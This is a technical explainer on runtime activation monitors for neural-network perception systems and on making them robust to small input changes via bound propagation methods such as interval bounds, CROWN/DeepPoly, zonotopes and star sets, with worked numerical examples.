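# Provably robust activation monitors built with bound propagation

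## What does an activation monitor check, and why does it give false alarms?

An activation monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and warns when the network's internal values fall outside a set recorded from the training data. Engineers want this check because a classifier returns one of the classes it learned for any input, often with high confidence. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of a scooter that a network labels as a car. The label doesn't show the error, but the scooter may well produce a combination of internal values that no training image produced, and a monitor can check for that.

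Most of this work concerns cameras in cars and aircraft. Engineers collect training data under the intended operating conditions, such as certain roads in daylight and without ice. Safety standards call these conditions the operational design domain. The monitor should give a warning when the vehicle is outside this domain, and only then.

### Layers, neurons and ReLU

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on. The first list is the input (the pixel values of an image, for instance) and the last is the network's answer. If gᵏ stands for the computation in layer k, then the values at layer k for an input x are

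Gᵏ(x) = gᵏ( … g²( g¹(x) ) … ).

Each number in a layer belongs to one neuron. In the standard design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training fixes the weights, and after that the same input always gives the same values in every layer.

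Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a monitored layer of two neurons. All nine activation vectors in their example fit these formulas:

- neuron 1 = max(0, 0.8x₂ − 0.2x₁)
- neuron 2 = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂)

For the input (0.9, 0.2), neuron 1 computes 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02, which ReLU turns into 0, and neuron 2 computes 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The activation vector is therefore (0, 0.39).

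### Why monitors use layers near the output

Comparing new images with the training images directly, without the network, would be unreliable because closeness in pixels is a poor guide to content. Two photographs of the same car can differ in nearly every pixel. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes how early layers mostly preserve distances between raw inputs, while later layers bring together the inputs that the network treats alike for its decision. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume in their method that, near the output, inputs of one class give similar values and inputs of different classes give different ones.

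The measurements support the assumption fairly well, so a late layer is a sensible default, but there are exceptions. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compared single layers across several architectures and found that most architectures detected unusual inputs best at or near the final layer. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found intermediate layers that consistently detected unusual inputs better than the network's output scores did, but the best layer changed with the kind of unusual input, so it could not easily be picked in advance. Yahiaoui and colleagues tried adding earlier layers to a monitor on the second-to-last layer. They scored each version on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar images. For a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, the extra layers raised the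 score from 92.5 to 95.5 on images very unlike the familiar ones. For a network with a hundred classes, the extra layers lowered the score from 79.6 to 76.2 on unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones.

### Two plain monitors: boxes and patterns

A plain monitor is one that an engineer builds only from the activations of the training inputs themselves. There are two basic kinds.

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checks whether a layer's neuron values lie inside a box. To build the box, the engineer runs the training set through the trained network and records the smallest value Lⱼ and largest value Uⱼ of each neuron j in the monitored layer. In operation, the monitor warns if any neuron's value is below its Lⱼ or above its Uⱼ. The box has one dimension per neuron, so it is a rectangle when the layer has two neurons. The monitor stores two numbers per neuron, however large the training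 set, and makes two comparisons per neuron to check an input.

Henzinger and colleagues build separate boxes for each class and compare a new input only with the boxes of the class the network predicts. They also split each class into clusters and give every cluster its own box, because one box around scattered points encloses a lot of empty space. The small example needs only one box per class. Five training inputs of one class yield the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39), and the tightest box around them spans [0, 0.04] for neuron 1 and [0.27, 0.39] for neuron 2.

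Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka record on-off patterns instead. They assign each neuron a 1 if its value exceeds a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Zero is the natural threshold for a ReLU layer, because ReLU passes positive values unchanged and sets all others to zero. The resulting string of bits is the input's activation pattern. The monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training inputs, again separately for each class, and warns when a new input's pattern is not in the store.

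The two designs lose different information. Suppose exactly one of neurons 1 and 2 is active on each training input. The pattern monitor stores 10 and 01 and warns on 11. The box stores only each neuron's range, from zero to some maximum, so it accepts an input that activates both within those ranges. But if a neuron is ten times as active as it ever was in training, the pattern doesn't change and only the box warns.

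A layer of 40 neurons has more than a trillion possible words, so monitors usually store patterns in a binary decision diagram. In this graph, each node stands for one bit and has two outgoing edges, one for 0 and one for 1. To look up a word, the program starts at the top and follows the edge for each bit until it reaches an end point marked "stored" or "not stored". This takes at most one step per neuron. The diagram stays compact because its construction merges identical parts and drops any node whose two edges lead to the same place, so a bit that doesn't affect the result needs no node. Size is still a constraint. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 bits and suggest monitoring only the most influential neurons of a wide layer. When Henzinger and colleagues tried the method for comparison, they ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons with 8 gigabytes available.

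### What a plain monitor guarantees

Both monitors are guaranteed never to warn on an input that the engineer used to build them, because the stored set contains every vector or word used in the construction and the network computes the same values each time. A warning therefore proves that the input was not used to build the monitor. Cheng and colleagues consider such a monitor easier to certify because the guarantee holds with certainty and needs no assumption about probabilities.

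This guarantee is weak for a moving vehicle, though, because a camera almost never captures the same image twice, and the proof does not cover an image that differs even slightly.

In the small example, changing one input value by 0.01 is enough to trigger a warning. The upper limit of 0.39 for neuron 2 comes from a single training input, (0.9, 0.2). If that input changes to (0.91, 0.2), neuron 1 stays at 0, but neuron 2 rises to 0.273 + 0.12 = 0.393, which puts the vector outside the box. The box of the other class begins at 0.3 for neuron 1, so it does not contain the vector either. The monitor therefore warns on (0.91, 0.2), even though it accepts (0.9, 0.2) with certainty.

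The tightest box touches a training vector on every side, because each Lⱼ and each Uⱼ is a value that some training input produced. Any change to that input that pushes the neuron's value past the limit causes a warning, however small the change is. The only exceptions are lower limits at zero, because ReLU never outputs a negative value.

Pattern monitors have the same weakness at the threshold. The input (0.7, 0.2) gives neuron 1 a value of 0.02 and produces the pattern 11. At (0.7, 0.17), the neuron's weighted sum is −0.004 and the pattern becomes 01. The monitor raises no alarm here because other training inputs of the class also produced 01. But 40 neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, so one flipped bit can easily produce a pattern that the monitor has not recorded.

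### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is a warning on an input that belongs to the intended operating conditions. A missed detection is silence on an input from outside them, and the detection rate is the share of such outside inputs that do cause a warning. (Some authors draw the line elsewhere and ask whether the network's answer was right. The two questions often have the same answer, but not always: a network can classify a strange image correctly and a familiar one wrongly.)

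Plain pattern monitors can produce many false alarms. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on validation images, which come from the same collection as the training images but are not used for training. On handwritten digits, the monitor warned on 7.66% of the images, although the network misclassified only 1.19%. A monitor for the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign network warned on 32.92%, although the network misclassified only 3.27%. In both cases, only about one warning in ten was for an image the network had misclassified.

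Boxes are likely to give some false alarms even if nothing about the world changes. Suppose n training inputs and one new input are all drawn independently from the same source. The chance that the new input has the strictly largest value on a given neuron is at most 1/(n+1), and the same holds for the smallest. With d neurons there are 2d ways to fall outside, so the false-alarm rate of a single tight box is at most 2d/(n+1) on average, or about 17% for 84 neurons and 1,000 inputs. The true rate will usually be lower because neuron values tend to be correlated, but the bound gives a rough idea of how much data a tight box may need. It also fits what Henzinger and colleagues found with traffic signs, where fewer than 1,000 training images per class were too few for the boxes to stabilize.

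They distinguish two causes of false warnings. If the vector lies far outside every box, the network processed the input in a way that never occurred in training, and the remedy is more training data. If it lies just outside a box, that box is too tight and should be enlarged.

If an engineer replaces the stored set with a larger one that contains it, the new monitor accepts every input the old one accepted, so false alarms and correct detections can each only fall or stay the same. A monitor that accepts everything never gives a false alarm but never detects anything. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that warns about every input makes the system safe but useless. Cheng and colleagues want a stored set that is "abstract enough, but not too abstract". The important measure in practice is how many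 false alarms an enlargement removes for each detection it loses, which depends on where the engineer adds the extra room. For example, the engineer can widen every interval by a fixed percentage or accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few bits.

A missed detection can let a hazardous operation go ahead, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to disregard the alerts (*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put a box monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 test images. The monitor correctly rejected 4.0% of all images and wrongly rejected 6.6%, so it rejected more correct outputs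 than wrong ones and still missed about four fifths of the errors. Adding two monitors of other types raised the correct rejections to 9.7% and the wrong ones to 31.1%. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

### The race track

False alarms on a laboratory race track motivated a different way of building activation monitors. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, describes a vehicle whose network computed waypoints from camera images while an activation monitor ran alongside. Monitors of this type had done well on tidy image collections, but on the track they gave warnings when the vehicle was inside its intended conditions and nothing unusual was happening. Cheng attributes this to the randomness of data collection, including tiny changes in lighting over the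 day, and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate that is unacceptable for autonomous driving. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, take ten images per second as a realistic speed for a driving system. At that speed, a 1% rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Cheng reports that adding the validation data to the stored set was not enough, but he gives no separate figures for that attempt, so it is hard to tell how far it fell short. It probably fell short because validation images are just more single points from the same finite collection. They push some sides of the box outward, but each new side still passes exactly through a recorded vector, and a small change in lighting can move an input across it.

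For each training input, Cheng's robust monitor stores bounds on the activations that any change to that input, up to a chosen size, could cause. An input that differs from a training input by no more than that size can therefore never set off a warning.

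## How can one bound every activation that a small input change can produce?

The methods for computing such bounds come from neural network verification, which typically aims to prove that no small change to an image alters the label a network gives it. Building a monitor requires only the part of that work that bounds the neuron values of one layer.

### The neighbourhood and the reachable set

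The neighbourhood of an input x contains every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most Δ:

N(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ Δ for every i }

Δ is the perturbation radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and Δ = 0.01, each pixel can become brighter or darker by up to 0.01, independently of the others. The neighbourhood is a box centred on x.

The reachable set contains all activation vectors that these inputs produce at the monitored layer k:

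R(x) = { Gᵏ(x′) : x′ in N(x) }

Cheng also allows the change to happen inside the network, where each value in the output of a chosen layer k_p, the perturbation layer, may move by up to Δ. Setting k_p = 0 means changing the input itself, as all the examples below do. For larger k_p, the calculations are the same but start at a later layer.

For each neuron j of the monitored layer, the engineer wants a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ that enclose the neuron's values across all of R(x). Bounds are sound if they include every value that can occur. Cheng's definition requires only soundness, which even the interval from minus infinity to infinity satisfies. The methods therefore differ in how much unreachable space their bounds include and how long they take.

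### Why not sample, or compute the set exactly?

No number of samples can prove a bound on the activations. Running the network on many slightly changed copies of x and recording the extremes yields only values inside the reachable set, so the recorded limits can be too narrow.

Activation ranges estimated from random input changes are usually much too narrow in high dimensions. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixel values and each pixel may change by up to 0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in the same direction, the sum changes by 78.4. If one draws each change independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the sum typically changes by about 1.6, and the largest change in a million draws is only around 8.

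Checking every image whose pixels are all at their lowest or highest allowed values is also infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that two values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ versions of a 784-pixel image. Checking them all could still miss the network's extreme value, because a ReLU network can reach it in the middle of the neighbourhood. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is smallest on [−1, 1] at 0, not at either end.

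A guided search does better than random draws but can still miss the worst case. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight for which a gradient search with 200 steps and ten restarts found no harmful change of up to 0.1 per pixel. An exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

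Exact calculation is possible in principle. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so if no neuron's weighted sum changes sign within the neighbourhood, the network is linear there and its reachable set is easy to compute. A neuron is undecided if its weighted sum is negative for some inputs in the neighbourhood and positive for others, and an exact method has to treat the two cases separately. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the result is a union of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as polygons and their higher-dimensional counterparts. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give a worst case of 2ᴺ pieces for N neurons, though the actual number is usually much smaller.

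There is probably no fast way to compute exact bounds for every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows the same for networks that use only ReLU. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. A monitor needs bounds for every input in the training set, but the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours for one input on a network of 300 neurons, according to Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

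Bound propagation avoids the case distinctions. It passes the whole neighbourhood through the network layer by layer, and wherever the exact set of activations becomes too complicated, it replaces that set with a simpler one that contains it.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval per neuron. Gowal and colleagues use it to train networks that are provably robust, but the calculation works on any trained network. They describe each interval by its centre c and its radius r, which is half its width. A layer that computes Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b the list of constants, transforms them as follows:

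- new centre = Wc + b
- new radius = |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed

The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. Moving input i by at most rᵢ changes a neuron's weighted sum by at most |wᵢ|rᵢ. In the worst case, all these changes push the sum the same way, so the new radius is the sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ over all inputs. For a single layer and a box of inputs, the resulting interval for each neuron is exact.

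ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest and largest outputs come from its smallest and largest inputs. An interval [l, u] therefore becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Applying the function to both endpoints also works for other activation functions that never decrease, such as the sigmoid.

A small made-up network shows the method at work. It has two inputs, a hidden layer with ReLU and a monitored layer without it, so the monitored values can be negative:

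- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₁ = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1
- z₂ = h₁ + h₂ − 0.9

For the input A = (0.6, 0.2) and Δ = 0.1, the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have centres 0.8 and 0.4. Each has radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, because the radii add even when the inputs are subtracted. The sums therefore lie in [0.6, 1.0] and [0.2, 0.6]. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU does not change them. In the monitored layer, z₁ has centre 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and z₂ has centre 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.3. Both have radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so IBP gives [−0.1, 0.7] for each.

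For the input B = (0.3, 0.7), x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.6, −0.2]. The second interval is entirely negative, so h₂ is 0 throughout the neighbourhood. Therefore z₁ = h₁ − 0.1 lies in [0.7, 1.1] and z₂ = h₁ − 0.9 lies in [−0.1, 0.3].

### Why the bounds for A are too wide

The bounds for B are the best possible, but those for A are twice as wide as they should be. The lower limit z₁ = −0.1 requires h₁ and h₂ to both be 0.6. In this neighbourhood, h₁ is 0.6 only for the input (0.5, 0.1), where h₂ is 0.4. The two neurons share their inputs, so their values depend on each other, but separate intervals don't record that dependence.

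The true range follows from writing out the formulas. Both sums are positive near A, so ReLU does nothing and

- z₁ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 2x₂ − 0.1
- z₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.9 = 2x₁ − 0.9

When x₁ is in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ is in [0.1, 0.3], both values lie in [0.1, 0.5]. The two occurrences of x₁ in the formula for z₁ cancel, but IBP counts both occurrences as possible sources of change.

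*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the tightest possible box has radius |W₂W₁|Δ, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|Δ. The IBP radius can be larger because IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign cannot cancel. In the paper's words, it loses "all relational information between variables". Near A, where the example network is linear, the tightest box has radius 0.2 and the IBP box has radius 0.4.

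They also prove that IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network if no two paths from the same input to the same output have weight products of opposite signs. Each path runs through one hidden neuron, and its weight product is the product of the two weights along it. Near B, h₂ is switched off, so only the path through h₁ connects each input to each output, and the condition holds. In networks with ordinary weights the condition rarely holds, and the excess width of the bounds tends to grow with depth unless training counteracts it.

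Even the tightest possible intervals can enclose vectors that never occur. Near B, z₁ is always 0.8 larger than z₂, so the reachable set is a line segment from (0.7, −0.1) to (1.1, 0.3). The box around it also contains (0.7, 0.3), which no input near B produces. No bounding method can exclude these extra vectors if its result must be a box.

### Symbolic bound propagation

Symbolic bound propagation stores two linear expressions for each neuron instead of the numeric interval that IBP stores. One expression is never above the neuron's value, and the other is never below it. Both refer to the previous layer, so the program substitutes backwards until only the network's inputs remain, and it inserts the input intervals only at that point. The best-known versions are CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, and DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues.

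For A, as in the calculation above, the program derives 2x₂ − 0.1 and 2x₁ − 0.9, which gives the exact interval [0.1, 0.5] for both. For B, it finds the same intervals as IBP.

Neither input has an undecided neuron, and undecided neurons are what makes the method approximate. If a neuron's weighted sum y lies in [l, u], there are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, ReLU(y) = y.
- If u ≤ 0, ReLU(y) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, then a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1.

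In the last case the upper expression is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The graph of ReLU bends upwards, so it stays on or below this line between those points. The lower expression is sound because a·y is at most 0 when y is negative and at most y when y is positive. CROWN and DeepPoly set the slope a to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. They use a = 1 if u is larger than |l| and a = 0 if it is smaller.

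To get an upper bound on a later expression, the program substitutes the upper line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each neuron with a negative one. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

The input C = (0.5, 0.4) has an undecided neuron. The first sum lies in [0.7, 1.1], so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The second, y = x₁ − x₂, lies in [−0.1, 0.3], which gives

y ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.75y + 0.075

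For the upper bound of z₁ = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1, the program subtracts the smallest allowed h₂, which is y, and gets 2x₂ − 0.1, which is at most 0.9. For the lower bound, it subtracts the largest allowed h₂ and gets 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.175, which is at least 0.45. The true range of z₁ is [0.5, 0.9], so the symbolic lower bound is 0.05 too low and the upper bound is exact. IBP gives a wider range, [0.3, 1.0].

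The gap widens when more neurons are undecided. The running example in the DeepPoly paper starts with the same two sums but lets both inputs range over [−1, 1], which leaves both neurons undecided. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2, but DeepPoly bounds it by 3 and IBP by 4.

DeepPoly could use both lower lines, 0 and y, for an undecided neuron, which would be tighter than choosing one. Singh and colleagues chose one because keeping both would multiply the number of expressions at every substitution, and a neuron that depends on p undecided ones could end up with 2ᵖ of them. With a single line, the lower bound on a ReLU output can be negative, although ReLU never outputs a negative number. For C, the symbolic lower bound on h₂ is −0.1, while IBP gives 0. Since both methods are sound, an engineer can run both and keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound.

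### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope also records shared dependencies, but it uses a list of noise terms instead of upper and lower expressions. Each noise term e₁, e₂, … can take any value between −1 and 1, and every neuron's value is a centre plus multiples of these terms. For A, the inputs are x₁ = 0.6 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.1e₂. The hidden values become h₁ = 0.8 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and h₂ = 0.4 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂, and subtraction cancels e₁ to leave z₁ = 0.3 + 0.2e₂, which again gives [0.1, 0.5]. This form represents linear layers exactly. Each undecided ReLU adds one noise term, because the method encloses the bent graph in a parallelogram whose upper and lower edges have the same slope. For C, this is a little looser than CROWN's choice of slopes. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) introduced the general approach of analysing networks with simplified sets, and *Fast and Effective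 Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, a system built around zonotopes made for neural networks.

Star sets also allow constraints between the variables. A star consists of a centre, a list of direction vectors, and a set of linear inequalities that say which combinations of the directions are allowed. A linear layer changes only the centre and the directions, and cutting the set along a plane only adds an inequality. Both operations take little computation, which is why *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of the same name, uses stars instead of the usual description of a polytope. Tran and colleagues' exact method splits the star in two at every undecided neuron. For C it would treat x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately and find the true ranges. Their approximate method keeps a single star and adds one variable and three inequalities per undecided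 neuron (h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and the upper line), so it can use both lower lines, while DeepPoly has to choose one. The program then has to solve linear optimization problems to find a neuron's limits.

The table gives the bounds for all three inputs. A single approximate star gives the same intervals here as the symbolic method.

| Input | Value | IBP | Zonotope | Symbolic | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
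| A = (0.6, 0.2) | z₁ | [−0.1, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| | z₂ | [−0.1, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| B = (0.3, 0.7) | z₁ | [0.7, 1.1] | [0.7, 1.1] | [0.7, 1.1] | [0.7, 1.1] |
| | z₂ | [−0.1, 0.3] | [−0.1, 0.3] | [−0.1, 0.3] | [−0.1, 0.3] |
| C = (0.5, 0.4) | z₁ | [0.3, 1.0] | [0.45, 0.925] | [0.45, 0.9] | [0.5, 0.9] |
| | z₂ | [−0.2, 0.5] | [−0.125, 0.35] | [−0.1, 0.35] | [−0.1, 0.3] |

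All these intervals are sound in exact arithmetic; the rounding errors of real computers need separate care.

### What the methods cost per input

Gowal and colleagues note that IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Building a plain monitor already requires one run per training input, so IBP adds little computation. Cheng says the bounds can be computed with boxes, zonotopes or star sets, and his implementation used boxes, which is IBP.

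Symbolic bounds take much more computation than IBP. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues report that the computation grows with m²n³, compared with mn² for IBP. The extra factor of m·n, about 4,000 for four layers of 1,024 neurons, arises because the program must compute the limits l and u of every hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines, so it repeats the backward substitution for each layer in turn.

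On one processor core, CROWN took an average of 3.6 seconds per image for a four-layer network of this width and 16.7 seconds for a seven-layer one. At those speeds, 50,000 training images would take about two days for the first network and almost ten for the second. Building a monitor would probably take less time, because it uses one fixed Δ, while these runs computed bounds for several radii per image to find the largest one CROWN could certify. The images are independent, so an engineer can also spread them over many processors.

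Zonotopes take a similar amount of time. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ needed 133 seconds on average for a network with 88,500 hidden neurons. At that rate, processing 50,000 images one after another would take about 77 days. The running time of star sets depends heavily on the number of undecided neurons. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Tran and colleagues found that their approximate method was 118 times faster than Reluplex on average, and their exact method, run on several cores, was 19 times faster. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reports that the exact method is often infeasible for very large networks, and also describes a "relaxed" star that accepts still looser bounds.

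The software has improved a lot since those measurements. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that runs on graphics processors, came first, and NNV came fifth. The library behind α,β-CROWN handles convolutions, recurrent networks and transformers as well as plain chains of layers. MATLAB, a standard program in engineering, has had an interface to α,β-CROWN since release R2026a. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the interface on the collision-avoidance networks.

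α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds, and if that isn't enough, it splits undecided neurons into their two cases. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, explain why splitting helps so much: with y restricted to one side of zero, ReLU is a straight line again and the neuron adds no error. But every further split can double the number of cases, so they split only the neurons that seem to matter most for the result. In the competition a tool may spend minutes on one question about one neighbourhood. Someone building a monitor has to bound every monitored neuron for every training input, so the fast propagation step is likely to be more useful there than the splitting.

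## How are these bounds turned into a monitor?

To build a plain monitor, a program runs the network on every training input and adds each activation vector to the stored set. Cheng's construction, which appeared at the Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference in 2021, keeps this loop but adds bounds instead of vectors:

1. Start with an empty monitor.
2. For the next training input, compute bounds [lⱼ, uⱼ] on every monitored neuron j. The bounds must be sound for all changes of up to Δ at the perturbation layer.
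3. Convert the bounds into the form the monitor stores, such as intervals or bits.
4. Add the result to the stored set, and return to step 2 until no training inputs remain.

The program never removes anything from the set, so the set ends up covering the bounds of every training input, and no input within Δ of a training input can trigger a warning. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so an engineer can split the training set between machines and merge the results, or add new data later without repeating the old calculations. Setting Δ = 0 is a useful check on the code, because IBP then returns each neuron's actual value as both limits and the loop produces the plain monitor.

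### The robust box

A box monitor stores intervals, so step 3 leaves the bounds as they are. In step 4 the program updates the limits of the box:

- Lⱼ becomes min(Lⱼ, lⱼ)
- Uⱼ becomes max(Uⱼ, uⱼ)

Lⱼ starts at infinity and Uⱼ at minus infinity, so the first training input's bounds replace both. For each neuron, the finished box runs from the smallest lower bound to the largest upper bound across all training inputs.

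Suppose the training set contains only the two inputs used above, A = (0.6, 0.2) and B = (0.3, 0.7), and Δ is 0.1. Their activation vectors are (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), so the plain box is [0.3, 0.9] × [0.1, 0.3]. For the robust box, IBP gives [−0.1, 0.7] for both neurons near A, and [0.7, 1.1] for the first neuron and [−0.1, 0.3] for the second near B. Symbolic bounds are the same near B but shrink both intervals near A to [0.1, 0.5]. The table shows the resulting boxes and the pattern sets derived in the next part.

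| | Plain | Robust, IBP | Robust, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | [0.3, 0.9] × [0.1, 0.3] | [−0.1, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.7] | [0.1, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.5] |
| Area of the box | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Pattern set (threshold 0) | {11} | {00, 01, 10, 11} | {10, 11} |

The robust box is five times as large as the plain one with symbolic bounds and eight times as large with IBP. A new input, (0.65, 0.15), differs from A by 0.05 in each coordinate and produces the vector (0.2, 0.4). The plain box warns, and both robust boxes accept it, as intended. Another new input, (0.44, 0.04), differs from A by 0.16 in each coordinate, more than Δ, and produces (−0.02, −0.02). The plain and symbolic boxes warn, but the IBP box accepts it. No input within 0.1 of A or B takes z₁ below 0.1, so the IBP box accepts this vector only because its bounds are loose.

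### On-off patterns and don't-care bits

The threshold cⱼ of neuron j can be zero or, as Cheng also suggests, the average of the values seen in training. With bounds instead of a single value, there are three cases:

- If lⱼ > cⱼ, the bit is 1, because the neuron is on throughout the neighbourhood.
- If uⱼ ≤ cⱼ, the bit is 0, because the neuron is off throughout.
- Otherwise the program writes "–", a don't-care bit, which means that both 0 and 1 count as normal.

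A word with don't-care bits stands for every pattern you can get by filling them in. For example, 1– stands for 10 and 11, and the program adds both to the stored set.

In the example, A and B both have the pattern 11, so the plain monitor stores only that. Under symbolic bounds, A still gives 11 because both its intervals lie above zero, but B gives 1– because z₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. The robust monitor therefore stores 10 and 11. The pattern 10 matters because the input (0.22, 0.66), which is within 0.1 of B, produces (0.78, −0.02) and would set off the plain monitor.

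Under IBP, both of A's intervals contain zero, so its word is – –. The monitor therefore stores all four patterns and can never issue a warning. One training input with a fully open word is enough to cause this, regardless of the other inputs in the training set.

The stored bit patterns can change suddenly as Δ grows, while the limits of a box move gradually. Near A, IBP gives each neuron the interval 0.3 ± 4Δ. At Δ = 0.07, the IBP monitor still stores only 10 and 11, but at Δ = 0.075 the interval reaches zero and each bit can be 0 or 1. The true interval is 0.3 ± 2Δ, so a neuron can't switch off until Δ reaches 0.15.

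As with boxes, even exact bounds can admit combinations that never occur. If two neurons always switch on and off together within a neighbourhood, their bounds leave both bits undetermined, so the word admits all four patterns even though the network produces only 00 and 11.

### How large can the decision diagram become?

A word with 30 don't-care bits stands for about a billion patterns, too many to list. A binary decision diagram can store the word without listing them because it needs no node for a bit that doesn't affect the result. Cheng gives the example (1, –, –, 0), which stands for four patterns, but the diagram only has to check that the first bit is 1 and the last is 0. A single word needs one node per fixed bit, so a word over 40 neurons with 30 don't-care bits takes ten nodes, compared with 40 for a complete pattern.

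A monitor stores the union of thousands of such words, though, and a union can be much larger than its parts. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares many ways of storing sets of words. It shows that a list of complete words, which is what a plain monitor stores, always fits into a decision diagram with at most one node per bit of each word. This limit no longer holds when the words have open bits.

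The size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it checks the bits. For example, a set of twenty words over 40 neurons could be built so that word 1 fixes bits 1 and 21 to 1 and leaves the rest open, word 2 does the same with bits 2 and 22, and so on up to bits 20 and 40. If the diagram checks the bits in the order 1, 21, 2, 22, …, it needs 42 nodes, counting the two end points. If it checks them in the order 1, 2, 3, …, 40, it needs about two million, because it has to keep track of exactly which of the first twenty bits were 1.

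A better bit order solves the problem here, but finding the best one is NP-hard in general. In their 2023 overview, Cheng and colleagues suggest using heuristics to reorder the bits before the monitor is deployed. For some sets, no order keeps the decision diagram small. Darwiche and Marquis cite a family of sets over n² bits that can be described with only O(n³) words with open bits, but whose decision diagrams grow exponentially in every bit order.

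Cheng's statement that don't-care bits cause no exponential growth is therefore correct for the encoding of one word, but it does not extend to the finished monitor. It is unclear whether real networks come near the bad cases, because Cheng reports no diagram sizes. Don't-care bits can also make a diagram smaller. The IBP monitor in the example accepts everything, so its diagram has no decision nodes.

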